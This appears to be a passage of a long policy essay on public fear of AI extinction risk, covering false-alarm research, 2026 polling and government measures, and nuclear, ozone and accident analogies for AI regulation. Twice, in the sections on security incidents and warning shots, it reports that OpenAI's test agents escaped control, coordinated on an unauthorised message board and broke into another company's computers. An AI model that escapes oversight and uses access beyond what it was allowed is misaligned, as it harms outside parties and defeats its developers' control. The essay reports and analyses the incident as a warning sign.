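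Much of the field evidence on false alarms comes from American tornado warnings, about three quarters of which are false. Simmons and Sutter's *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* compared parts of the United States between 1986 and 2004. Where the share of false alarms was one standard deviation higher, a tornado killed 12% to 29% more people, other things being equal. The study did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning, so another difference between the areas could be responsible.

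Trainor, Nagele and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, asked people what they had done during recent warnings. Residents of counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter, but they did not seem to know that their counties had more. About 65% of all respondents rated the frequency of false alarms in their area at 1 or 2 on a ten-point scale, although more than half of the warnings in most areas were false. People's impressions of the false-alarm rate did not predict what they did. It is hard to see how false alarms could change behaviour without people noticing them, which is a reason to be cautious about the result.

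A larger set of surveys in the south-eastern states found no such effect. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) questioned 4,162 people and found that the actual false alarm rate in their counties did not predict whether they took protective action. Those who believed false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to act.

Laboratory experiments can vary the number of false alarms directly. LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, had volunteers decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice, with advice from a computer. According to PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, participants followed the advice less often when 38 of its 56 recommendations to salt were false alarms, nine more false alarms than in the comparison condition. The effect was moderate.

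Failing to warn of a disaster can damage trust more than a false alarm does. In 1976 the authorities in Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people from the area around the La Soufrière volcano, but the major eruption they feared never came. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* reports that later assessments found the evacuation justified, while failures to warn of deadly eruptions elsewhere brought lasting criticism.

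These studies suggest that repeated false alarms can reduce the response to later warnings, but usually not by much. They offer less guidance about catastrophic risks. Successive tornado warnings come from the same agency, concern the same danger and prove right or wrong within the hour, while warnings about famine, computers and AI came from different people, decades apart. In a survey after the year-2000 bug, 63% of computer professionals and consumers thought it had been mostly hype, but this does not show that they became less willing to believe warnings about other dangers.

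How officials word a warning also matters. In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, advice worked best when it came with the probability of freezing. *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?* found a similar result using a game in which players decided whether to act on a forecast. An instruction alone lost credibility when nothing happened, because it had implied certainty. Combining the probability with a recommendation kept most of the benefits of each.

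## Public fear of AI and what it has led to

Nobody yet knows whether the warnings about AI are a false alarm, but people have had time to respond to them. In September 2026, most Americans told pollsters that AI might destroy humanity. About half of American workers were using AI in their jobs, and the federal government's main response to the September warnings was a set of voluntary promises from AI companies.

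### The warnings, 2023–26

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The signers included Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. No major laboratory paused, and Musk announced his own AI company that July.

The extinction statement followed in May and called for treating the risk as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the field's most eminent researchers. The statement was easier to sign than the letter because it did not call for any specific action.

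The warnings of September 2026 came from inside AI companies. Jacob Coxon, an engineer at Anthropic, publicly resigned and accused the companies of "gambling with our lives", GZERO Media reports. His former colleague Evan Hubinger, who leads research there on making AI behave as intended, agreed and estimated about a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within ten years. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then published an essay calling for outside evaluators to work inside the companies and for slower development in both the United States and China, though he admitted that the Chinese part would be difficult. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Musk quickly supported him.

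President Trump refused within days, saying that slowing down could give China the lead. The companies could not easily slow down together without him. Kommersant's *Politico*, a Russian report on the debate, notes that an agreement among competitors to delay their products might break American antitrust law.

Security incidents over the summer had made the warnings easier to believe. In one, OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a controlled test and broke into another company's computers, and at first neither company knew. The incidents did limited harm, but they showed that an AI system can do damage its developer neither intended nor noticed.

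AI researchers take the danger seriously but disagree about its size. In a 2023 survey, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5%, and the mean was 16%. The latest survey of this kind, published in September 2026, had a median of 10%, according to *الذكاء الاصطناعي بين الشرق والغرب*, an opinion article in the Saudi newspaper Okaz. The rise may partly reflect a different question, and both figures are opinions rather than calculations.

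### What people told pollsters

The polling firm Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico between 13 and 15 September, just after Amodei's essay appeared. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, which together make up the 63% in the headlines. Interfax's *Американцы полагают, что ИИ может уничтожить человечество* gives the remaining answers: 15% thought the risk very low, 7% saw none and 15% did not know. The answer options did not specify probabilities, so a "moderate" risk could mean 1% to one person and 30% to another.

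Public First asked the same question in the United States, Canada and four European countries. In each country, between 55% and 65% of respondents saw at least a moderate risk, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026). An average of 12% chose the most extreme answer, and Americans were more likely to choose it.

*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released by the Quinnipiac University Poll on 30 September, found an even higher figure, with 38% of Americans very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". The wording may have raised these numbers, since few people would deny that something could potentially happen. When asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Coxon and Hubinger had mainly warned about systems that escape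 human control, so many of those who shared their alarm seem to have had a different danger in mind.

Since 2023, YouGov has repeatedly asked how concerned people are that AI will "cause the end of the human race on Earth", which provides the best measure of change. In April 2023, YouGov found 46% of 20,810 adults very or somewhat concerned. By the end of 2024, the figure had fallen to 36%, according to MarketingProfs, while AI systems had become much more capable. YouGov (2025) then reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June. The fall looks like the later stages of Downs's issue-attention cycle, although concern rose again sooner than his model would suggest.

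Most of the growth since then seems to have been on the left. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The messengers may be part of the reason. Engagious (2026), a firm that tests political messages, tested the argument that people should worry because Musk, Altman and Amodei do. Liberals found it fairly convincing and conservatives did not. Trump's hostility to the warnings probably widened the gap too, but the surveys cannot separate the two influences.

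### Slow down, pause or stop

The share of Americans who want to hold AI back depends heavily on the choices a pollster offers. A 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the campaign group behind the 2023 letter, found the widest support for a pause. The Reuters/Ipsos results below come from The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. The results from AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and NORC, come from Labow (2026), *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, and newspaper reports.

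| Poll | When | Question | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | 2025 | Support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two thirds yes |
| Public First for Politico | 13–15 September 2026 | Pause because AI is good enough, or continue because of the benefits? | Pause 48%, continue 31% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing down be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
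| Quinnipiac | September 2026 | Which of four options for the pace of development? | Stop until safety can be evaluated 30%, slow down 47% |
| AP-NORC | September 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slow 8% |

Support for a halt falls from nearly two thirds to 30% when people can choose to slow down instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) similarly concluded that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. The Public First question also included a reason with each answer, and "good enough" may have attracted some people who were tired of new AI products. A politician could honestly cite any of these results, but only the general preference for a slower pace appears in all of them.

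Most voters already had this preference in August 2023, when 72% wanted to slow AI down, according to a poll cited in a memo by the campaign group Public Citizen (2026). Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that in February 2026, seven months before the September warnings, 63% said AI was advancing too quickly and another 16% were not sure. AP-NORC's September figure was nearly the same, at 64%.

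Other measures also moved little. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August, a rise small enough to be due to chance. Quinnipiac found that 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as in March. But 69% of Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the news about the companies' call for a slowdown. Most people had evidently heard the warnings, and most already agreed with them. Fear of extinction may have risen more sharply, since none of these polls included the same question about it in both August and late September.

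It is also too early to know whether September's alarm has lasted. AP-NORC published its results on 8 October but conducted the survey in September, when the subject was still in the news. The YouGov question would be the best to repeat, because it has already recorded one fall in concern.

### Why stated alarm may overstate conviction

Someone who tells a pollster that they are "concerned" about extinction may think it likely, or may only think it would be terrible, even if the chance is one in a million. Asking about likelihood avoids this ambiguity and gives lower figures. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June 2026, 27% thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct (discussed in Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

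Most voters who thought extinction likely did not treat AI as a top issue. Only 6% of the sample named AI as one of their two most important issues. About 2% both expected extinction and named AI, while 25% expected extinction but did not name it. That 25% probably did not hold the belief in the way they hold beliefs about practical concerns such as their rent.

People also rank AI low compared with other dangers. YouGov asked people in several Western countries to choose up to three things most likely to cause human extinction. In each country, 9% to 16% chose AI, while 53% to 65% chose nuclear war. The survey predates the September warnings, so AI might rank higher now. But few people now march against nuclear war, so ranking a danger high does not necessarily lead people to act either.

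Some poll answers are hard to reconcile. Android Central (2025) describes an October 2025 YouGov poll for Yahoo in which most Americans expected AI to destroy humanity one day, yet 61% thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. At least a tenth of respondents must have given both answers. Someone could consistently hold both views, for instance by expecting a terrorist to make a virus using an AI less intelligent than humans. But many of them had probably not thought about either question before.

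The fear may still be real, since a low ranking may reflect a sense that nothing can be done. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, who said that people relate to the film *Terminator*, in which robots try to wipe out humanity, and added, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". His greatest worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Jain also argues that opinion can harden quickly once a theoretical danger affects people's lives. If so, the polls describe a public that has not yet mobilised but could do so after a serious accident.

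### An audience at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) tested whether hearing the case that AI threatens human extinction changes people's minds. On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Attendees answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

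Respondents chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80% (midpoints of 50% and 70%).

The jump in the median makes the change look larger than it was. Most people (61%) did not change their answer, and the mean rose by only about six percentage points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median jumped because enough people near the middle moved up by one range. Of the 35 people who changed their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

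Newcomers' estimates changed the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments, but two people are too few to support any explanation.

The audience does not represent the public or Harvard. Its members had chosen to attend a talk about the end of humanity, and 93% already agreed with the wording of the 2023 extinction statement before the talk began. In earlier surveys that used the same wording, 70% of American voters and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates agreed. About 180 people attended, but the results cover only the 89 who answered both surveys, and those who skipped the second may have been less impressed by the talk.

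Some people may have felt that they were expected to give a higher number after an hour with the speaker, who also co-wrote the study. The study had no comparison group and no later survey. The result is good evidence that the talk changed some willing listeners' views for at least a few minutes, but it doesn't show whether they did anything afterwards.

### What people did

Many people who worry about AI must also be using it. Tech Trenches' *Everyone Hates AI. Half of Them Use It*, a newsletter by a software manager, compares two surveys from 2026. In June, 52% of Americans told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. In May, 52% of workers told Gallup they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 15% used it every day, up from 4% in 2023. As the newsletter notes, two separate surveys cannot show how many people both worry about AI and use it.

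People's continued use of AI is weak evidence that they don't fear it. A worker who gave up a chatbot would lose some benefit and would hardly change what the companies build next. People also went on with ordinary life in October 1962, when half of the Illinois sample was worried about Cuba. But use matters politically, because people who rely on an AI product for their work may resist rules that would take it away.

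Protests over the extinction risk have so far been small. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) includes a photograph of demonstrators outside New York's City Hall before a council hearing on AI safety, described in the caption as "a small group". No protest in the autumn of 2026 came close in size to those of 1982.

Opposition to data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, is much stronger. Texas Scorecard (2026) reports that 65% of Americans in Quinnipiac's March poll opposed an AI data centre in their community. Their reasons were mostly local, with 72% citing electricity costs and 64% citing water. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found less opposition at about the same time, with 49% against new data centres in their area and 21% in favour. Its question did not mention AI and let people answer "neither", which 30% did.

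Some campaigners connect the two causes. Common Dreams, a left-wing news site, quotes a call for "a pause on the development of AI models and data center construction". Fewer data centres could slow AI down, since larger models need more computing power. But a company that loses a planning dispute in one county can build in another or abroad. As long as the campaigns remain local, they are more likely to affect where data centres are built and who pays for the electricity than to slow AI down.

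Voters could express their views on AI in the midterm elections of November 2026, when the Democrats won both houses of Congress. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), describes AI as a newly prominent issue and says candidates of both parties discussed its effects on jobs, electricity bills and children who use chatbots. These concerns are real, but they are not about extinction. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, judged in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) that AI did not seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures. It also found that campaign groups funded by the AI industry did badly, while groups that favour safety rules did well. The groups' results may influence politicians more than the votes themselves, because candidates now have less reason to fear the industry's money.

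AP-NORC's results help explain why the issue did not decide more races. About four in ten Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own party would handle it better, so people who feared AI had no obvious way to vote on it.

### What governments did

The US government had begun to intervene before the September warnings. In June 2026 an executive order called for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (on the national security law website Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims one. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its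 two best models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Early access could reduce the danger if government testers find a harmful ability and the company then removes it or delays the release. The June withdrawals at least show that officials can keep a model off the market. It is unknown whether officials have made any model safer, partly because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information's article that month, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. A check before release also comes too late to prevent accidents inside a company, such as the escape of OpenAI's agents during a test.

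On 29 September, about two weeks after his refusal, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with AI companies. Its commitments are voluntary, and its name comes from an order issued the same day telling federal agencies to call all AI "Super Intelligence", as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). On 3 December the White House announced that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, according to Reuters in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026).

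Public fear may have helped produce the Accord. Trump signed it five weeks before an election, and in the AP-NORC poll 67% of Americans disapproved of how he was handling AI. But the companies' leaders had just asked for outside evaluators, so he could give them part of what they wanted without slowing anything down. Without records of what his advisers said, we cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

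The outside auditors are the most promising part of the Accord, because a company's own safety team answers to the executives who want to release the product. The auditors' value will depend on whether they can examine unreleased models, publish their findings and delay a launch. An auditing firm may be reluctant to do any of these if the company pays it and can replace it. As of 5 December the first deadline had not passed, so the Accord has produced only promises and deadlines, and there is no sign yet that it has affected the danger.

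Some binding law already exists. The European Union's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the European Commission can fine them. A 2025 California law requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. Both laws could make companies more careful, and an incident report could give others a useful warning. Neither law limits how capable a model may be. The EU has also postponed its separate duties for "high-risk" uses of AI until December 2027 and August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026).

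Congress had not passed a law of this kind by early December. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, according to The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026). An effective ban would address the danger in the September warnings more directly than any other proposal, but it would need a workable definition of superintelligence and a way to stop companies in other countries from building it.

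More modest rules would have much broader support. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 9% were against. Engagious tested possible policies and found that people supported them whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A law could therefore pass even if most voters don't believe that AI might kill them. The new Congress meets in January 2027, and strong legislation has become much more likely, according to Transformer. A bill would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

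## What carries over from the earlier episodes to AI

Both supporters and opponents of strict AI laws appeal to the history of the bomb, the ozone layer and nuclear power. It is easier to find a resemblance between AI and one of these cases than to show that the resemblance explains how that case turned out.

### What an argument from analogy needs

An argument from analogy concludes that two things known to be alike in some ways are probably alike in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives an example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 he observed that the other planets, like the Earth, orbit the sun, get light from it and turn on their axes, and that several have moons. He thought it "not unreasonable" to suppose that they had inhabitants too. The similarities were real, but Reid had no evidence that they were enough to produce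 life.

The philosopher Mary Hesse called the similarities between two cases horizontal relations, and the connections between features within one case, such as cause and effect, vertical relations. A long list of similarities proves little unless a vertical relation connects them to the outcome.

An analogy also needs the new case to share the features that justified the original decision, as a series of British rulings shows. In 1932 the House of Lords held a manufacturer liable to a customer who had fallen ill from a bottle of ginger beer with a dead snail in it. The manufacturer could have foreseen the harm, and the customer had no chance to examine the drink. Courts extended the principle to a firm whose careless repair made a lift collapse, but not to a workman injured by a faulty crane, because he had been able to inspect the crane and knew about its defects.

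A good analogy therefore needs a shared feature (a careless supplier), a reason why that feature produced the outcome (the victim could not check the product), and no difference that removes that reason (such as a workman who could check it). Even then, its conclusion is only plausible.

### Arms control between rivals

Arms control is the usual precedent for an agreement between the United States and China.

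1. The United States and the Soviet Union were rivals, yet they agreed to limit nuclear weapons.
2. They did so because both feared a war that would destroy them, and each could check much of what the other was doing.
3. The United States and China share a similar danger from AI and could also check on each other.
4. So they can agree to limit AI.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They cover the early years of the technology, military strategy, international agreements and domestic safety rules. The objections to the analogy that recur in these works are that private companies develop AI, software is easy to copy and hard to monitor, AI changes too fast for treaties, and governments disagree about the danger.

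The weakest objection is that private companies build AI, whereas the governments that signed the Cold War treaties owned the weapons. An article in War on the Rocks adds that American voters elect the president who can launch nuclear weapons, while the executives who release AI models answer to investors. This is a good reason to regulate the companies, but it does not show that governments cannot do so. Governments restricted CFCs, which private companies also made, and in June 2026 American officials forced Anthropic to withdraw two models.

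Copying is a more serious problem. A bomb requires rare materials and large plants, but Makrehchi (2025) points out in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* that an AI model can spread at little cost once its developer has released its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. No treaty could recall a model that thousands of people had already downloaded. Training a new frontier model, however, takes huge numbers of specialised chips from a few suppliers. Several of the works that Hatz reviewed therefore propose controlling chips as governments control uranium, although chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive.

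Critics also doubt that anyone could verify an agreement. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check independently, and that no comparable test can show in advance whether an AI system will do harm. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024), Scher and Thiergart concede that many of the ideal technical methods are not yet feasible, but think physical inspections of data centres could often replace them.

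Inspectors could probably enforce a limit on the computing power used to train a model, but they would find it much harder to tell how capable the model was. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would continue to improve AI under such a limit. SALT I had a similar gap, since it limited missile launchers but not warheads. An agreement with no checks would probably be worse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification and which some governments have violated.

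The speed of AI development makes effective action harder. The INF Treaty was signed six years after Reagan's first offer. Finke reports that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, and recommends letting countries leave an AI agreement with only four months' notice. Otherwise, an outsider could catch up while the members were still bound by the limits. Short notice need not prevent a treaty from lasting, since the 1963 test ban requires only three months.

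Even a verifiable treaty would need governments that wanted it. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use game theory in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* to examine when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in each country's own interest. Two of the researchers belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban. In their model, two countries each choose to race or pause. Winning safely is worth 1, both countries lose *C* if a superintelligence escapes control, and racing carries a 15% risk of that catastrophe.

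A simplified calculation shows how this works. A country that races while its rival pauses can expect to gain at most:

0.85 − 0.15*C*

This is negative if *C* is greater than about 5.7. A government that thinks losing control would be six times as bad as winning would be good should therefore not race against a rival that has paused, even if it is certain to win. But if it expects the rival to race, pausing alone would leave much of the danger and could also give the rival the lead.

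The full model includes the gap between the countries, the advantage of coming first and uncertainty about whether anyone can build a superintelligence. The temptation to race is greatest when the countries are nearly level, and Finke puts the American lead over China at only about seven months. Roussel and colleagues accept that there seems to be little room for a moratorium now, but they expect more as the perceived danger grows. Their evidence includes polls and statements by experts, which reveal little about how Trump or Xi would estimate *C*.

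Timing also weakens the analogy, because Washington and Moscow limited weapons that both already had. The Baruch Plan of 1946 is a closer precedent for stopping a technology before a rival acquires it. Chinese officials could object, as Soviet officials did then, that a pause would preserve the American lead. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, the columnist Andreas Kluth raises the further difference that AI systems may act on their own. Two governments that fully trusted each other could still lose control of them.

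Hatz argues that nuclear history is useful despite such differences because it provides concepts for thinking about rivalry and reasons to avoid plans like Baruch's, and makes it respectable to discuss bold proposals. These are sensible uses of history, but they do not make an agreement more likely. The record of arms control supports the narrower conclusion that rivals can limit things they can count once both are afraid. Computing power can be counted fairly well, but it is doubtful that both governments are afraid enough.

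### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol seems like a better precedent, because governments signed it before ozone loss had caused a disaster. The Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the ozone scientist Susan Solomon, looks to the treaty for lessons about AI.

1. Governments agreed to cut CFCs before the damage to the ozone layer had become a disaster.
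2. They did so because scientists had warned them of a danger to everyone.
3. Scientists are now warning of a danger to everyone from AI.
4. So governments can agree to control AI before it causes a disaster.

The second premise leaves out most of the reasons the treaty succeeded. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes its success to a clear scientific consensus, alternative technologies and financial help that made the treaty attractive to developing countries. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) adds that the treaty had a clearly defined scope. A government could list the chemicals it was giving up. "Dangerous AI" is much harder to define, since the same model may write advertisements and help with a cyberattack.

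AI also has no obvious substitute, whereas shoppers could replace their spray cans and DuPont could hope to sell alternatives to CFCs. Single-purpose systems could provide some of the benefits of general AI, but companies are investing in general models because these models can do many kinds of work. The closest equivalent to a safe refrigerant would be a reliable method of controlling very capable AI. Negotiators in 1987 had good reason to expect replacements for CFCs, but it is much less clear when, or whether, researchers will find such a method.

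AI also benefits far more people, in far more activities, than CFCs did. About half of American workers already use it, so strict limits would affect many more voters than a ban on spray propellants did. Companies and users could each point to something valuable they would lose, whereas the people who might be saved from a catastrophe cannot know who they are. Future skin cancer patients could not know either, but the EPA could estimate how many there would be.

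The United States also stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. But if only one country stopped developing superintelligence, it would still be in danger from the systems others built. This seems to be the same problem as in arms control, so one of the main reasons the ozone treaty worked doesn't apply to AI.

Finally, there is no agreed way to measure the danger of AI. Scientists could measure chlorine and ozone in the air, which allowed governments to start with a weak treaty and tighten it as the evidence improved. Finke considers how members of an AI agreement could decide when it was safe to relax its limits. They might appoint a council of experts to estimate the chance of human extinction over the next 25 years, or list technical problems that researchers must solve first. But some governments might care most about rogue systems and others about engineered pandemics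 or unemployment. Companies would also try to satisfy whatever test the agreement set, whether or not this made their products safer. A simple test would be easier to verify but would probably measure the danger less accurately.

Finke therefore recommends limits for a fixed period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing them. This resembles the Montreal Protocol's scheduled reviews. Other parts of the treaty could carry over too, such as restrictions on trade with countries that stay out. "Chips for Peace", a proposal Hatz describes, would share AI's benefits with members and restrict the supply of chips to non-members. The Montreal Protocol is a useful source of such methods, but it is weak evidence that governments will adopt them for AI.

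### A limited accident

Many people who doubt that warnings alone will move governments expect an accident to do so, as at Three Mile Island.

1. Three Mile Island did little physical harm but led to stricter regulation and a safer industry.
2. It did so because it frightened people and showed that a worse accident was possible.
3. AI will probably cause a limited accident before it causes a catastrophe.
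4. So effective regulation of AI will come in time.

In 2022 a summer research fellow studied the accident for lessons about AI and gave each lesson a probability. The fellow was 95% confident that an accident can change public opinion quickly and strongly, 90% confident that the reaction depends more on earlier discussion, press coverage and attitudes to those responsible than on the size of the accident, and 85% confident that campaigners are much more likely to succeed as part of a broader coalition. But the fellow thought it 80% likely that new laws would be ineffective by default, largely because the technical problems are complicated, and was more hopeful about the industry regulating itself.

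The case study took about 50 hours and covered one accident, and the fellow said the probabilities rested more on prior beliefs than on evidence from Three Mile Island, so the estimates are best read as one person's opinions. Even if they are right, they support only part of the argument, because they predict a strong public reaction followed by weak laws.

AI Impacts has collected a wider range of warning signs from several industries, along with the harm each did and the policies it contributed to. Because the collection consists of events that people used to promote policies, it cannot show how often such events are ignored. The 1977 incident at Davis-Besse, for example, was a warning that people largely ignored.

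*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk*, which calls for an immediate halt to frontier AI development, lists eight conditions for a warning shot to work. It must be likely to happen, come early enough, be sudden, be unexpected and make a strong impression. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further development, and a suitable policy must be ready. Three Mile Island met most of these conditions for nuclear power. The table compares it with two possible AI accidents on the conditions where they differ most.

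| Condition | Three Mile Island | Pandemic started with AI's help | AI-aided attack on power or water |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden | Yes | Yes | Perhaps not, if attacks worsen gradually |
| Unexpected | Yes, for most residents | Yes | Less so, since similar attacks have happened |
| People blame the technology | Yes | Difficult, as the pandemic's origin may be unclear | Probably |
| People turn against the technology | Yes | Doubtful, since AI would help find treatments | Doubtful, since AI would help with defence |

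*Warning Shots for AI Existential Risk* cites COVID-19 as evidence that great harm alone does not ensure action, since governments have done surprisingly little to prepare for the next pandemic. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, similarly rejects the "fantasy" that a smaller disaster would bring campaigners easy support.

AI has already had one accident to learn from, the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026. War on the Rocks reports that OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, which exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board before attacking the company Hugging Face to get information they needed. The incident has not yet led to a federal law, but nobody had to evacuate and there was very little to show on television, so a more visible accident could have a larger effect.

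An accident is also more useful if engineers can find its cause. *Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, notes that after a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1, NASA found the cause, and six of its seven later attempts to land on the moon succeeded. Investigators were also able to identify what went wrong at Three Mile Island. AI developers can likewise find and fix a hole in a test environment, but they often cannot explain why an AI system behaved as it did.

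The third premise is the most dangerous one to rely on, because the first serious AI accident may not be limited. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that a catastrophe would come without meaningful warning now looks weaker, partly because AI systems have developed unevenly. The July accident supports this, but it does not guarantee that the next accident will be small or leave time to respond. Three Mile Island led to safer American reactors but did not prevent Chernobyl seven years later, in a country with a different reactor design and a secretive government. An accident at an American AI company might do as little to change practices at a laboratory in China.

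### The cost of fear

Nuclear power also provides an argument against restricting AI.

1. Fear of accidents slowed the building of reactors, and pollution from the fuels burned instead did more harm than the accidents.
2. This happened because people's fear was out of proportion to the danger.
3. People are now afraid of AI, which could also be very useful.
4. So restricting AI because of this fear would do more harm than good.

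Venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) presents a more sweeping version of this view. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares the manifesto with texts by two groups critical of AI companies and finds that it treats stagnation, fear and excessive regulation as the enemy. The benefits that could be lost are large. Kluth, who wants AI development to slow down, points out that the main benefit of nuclear technology was electricity, whereas superintelligence might cure diseases and solve many other problems.

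The argument's weakness is that it assumes the danger from AI is small. Researchers can compare reactors with coal plants because both have operated for decades and even the worst reactor accident had a limited death toll. Nobody has a comparable record for AI systems more capable than people.

Suppose that delaying advanced AI by a year would lead to five million deaths because medical advances would arrive later. With about eight billion people alive, the delay would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. Someone who puts the danger at 10% could reasonably think that an extra year of safety research would achieve this, while someone who puts it at one in a million would consider the delay a terrible mistake. We cannot determine which of them is right from the history of nuclear power.

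It shows that caution can also harm people, and that those people are easy to overlook. It also suggests looking for measures that make a technology safer without stopping it, as INPO's inspections did for American reactors. If governments impose a pause, they should decide in advance how it could end. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment, and found that none specified conditions under which the whole treaty would end. Leaving out such conditions may be sensible for weapons that nobody should use, but with AI it could keep a valuable technology out of use long after it had become safe.

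### How much protest has changed decisions about technology

Whether or not fear of AI is justified, it is useful to know how much organised protest can affect a technology. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, argues in *The Coming Wave* that general-purpose technologies such as electricity nearly always spread despite efforts to contain them. Harrison (2023), in *Efficacy of AI Activism*, replies that these are the wrong comparisons, because inventors working largely on their own developed many of them, while a few very large companies build frontier AI amid rivalry between states. Harrison instead looked for technologies with similar commercial or strategic backing that people opposed for similar reasons.

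This choice of cases meets the test for analogies fairly well, because it is based on what drives a technology and not just on how widely people could use it. Harrison then estimated how far protest, including public advocacy, had raised the probability of eleven outcomes involving six technologies.

| Outcome | Estimated effect of protest (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Cancellation of SCoPEx, a Harvard experiment on reflecting sunlight | 30–60 |
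| Cancellation of SPICE, a similar British project | 10–30 |
| Kazakhstan gives up nuclear weapons | 5–15 |
| Sweden abandons its nuclear weapons programme | 1–15 |
| Reagan moves towards arms control | 20–40 |
| Later nuclear treaties | 5–15 |
| Stricter British climate policy in 2019 | 40–70 |
| Germany's phase-out of nuclear power | 10–30 |
| National bans on CFCs in the late 1970s | 5–25 |
| Stricter international limits on CFCs from 1990 | 1–10 |
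| Europe's informal moratorium on genetically modified crops | 30–50 |

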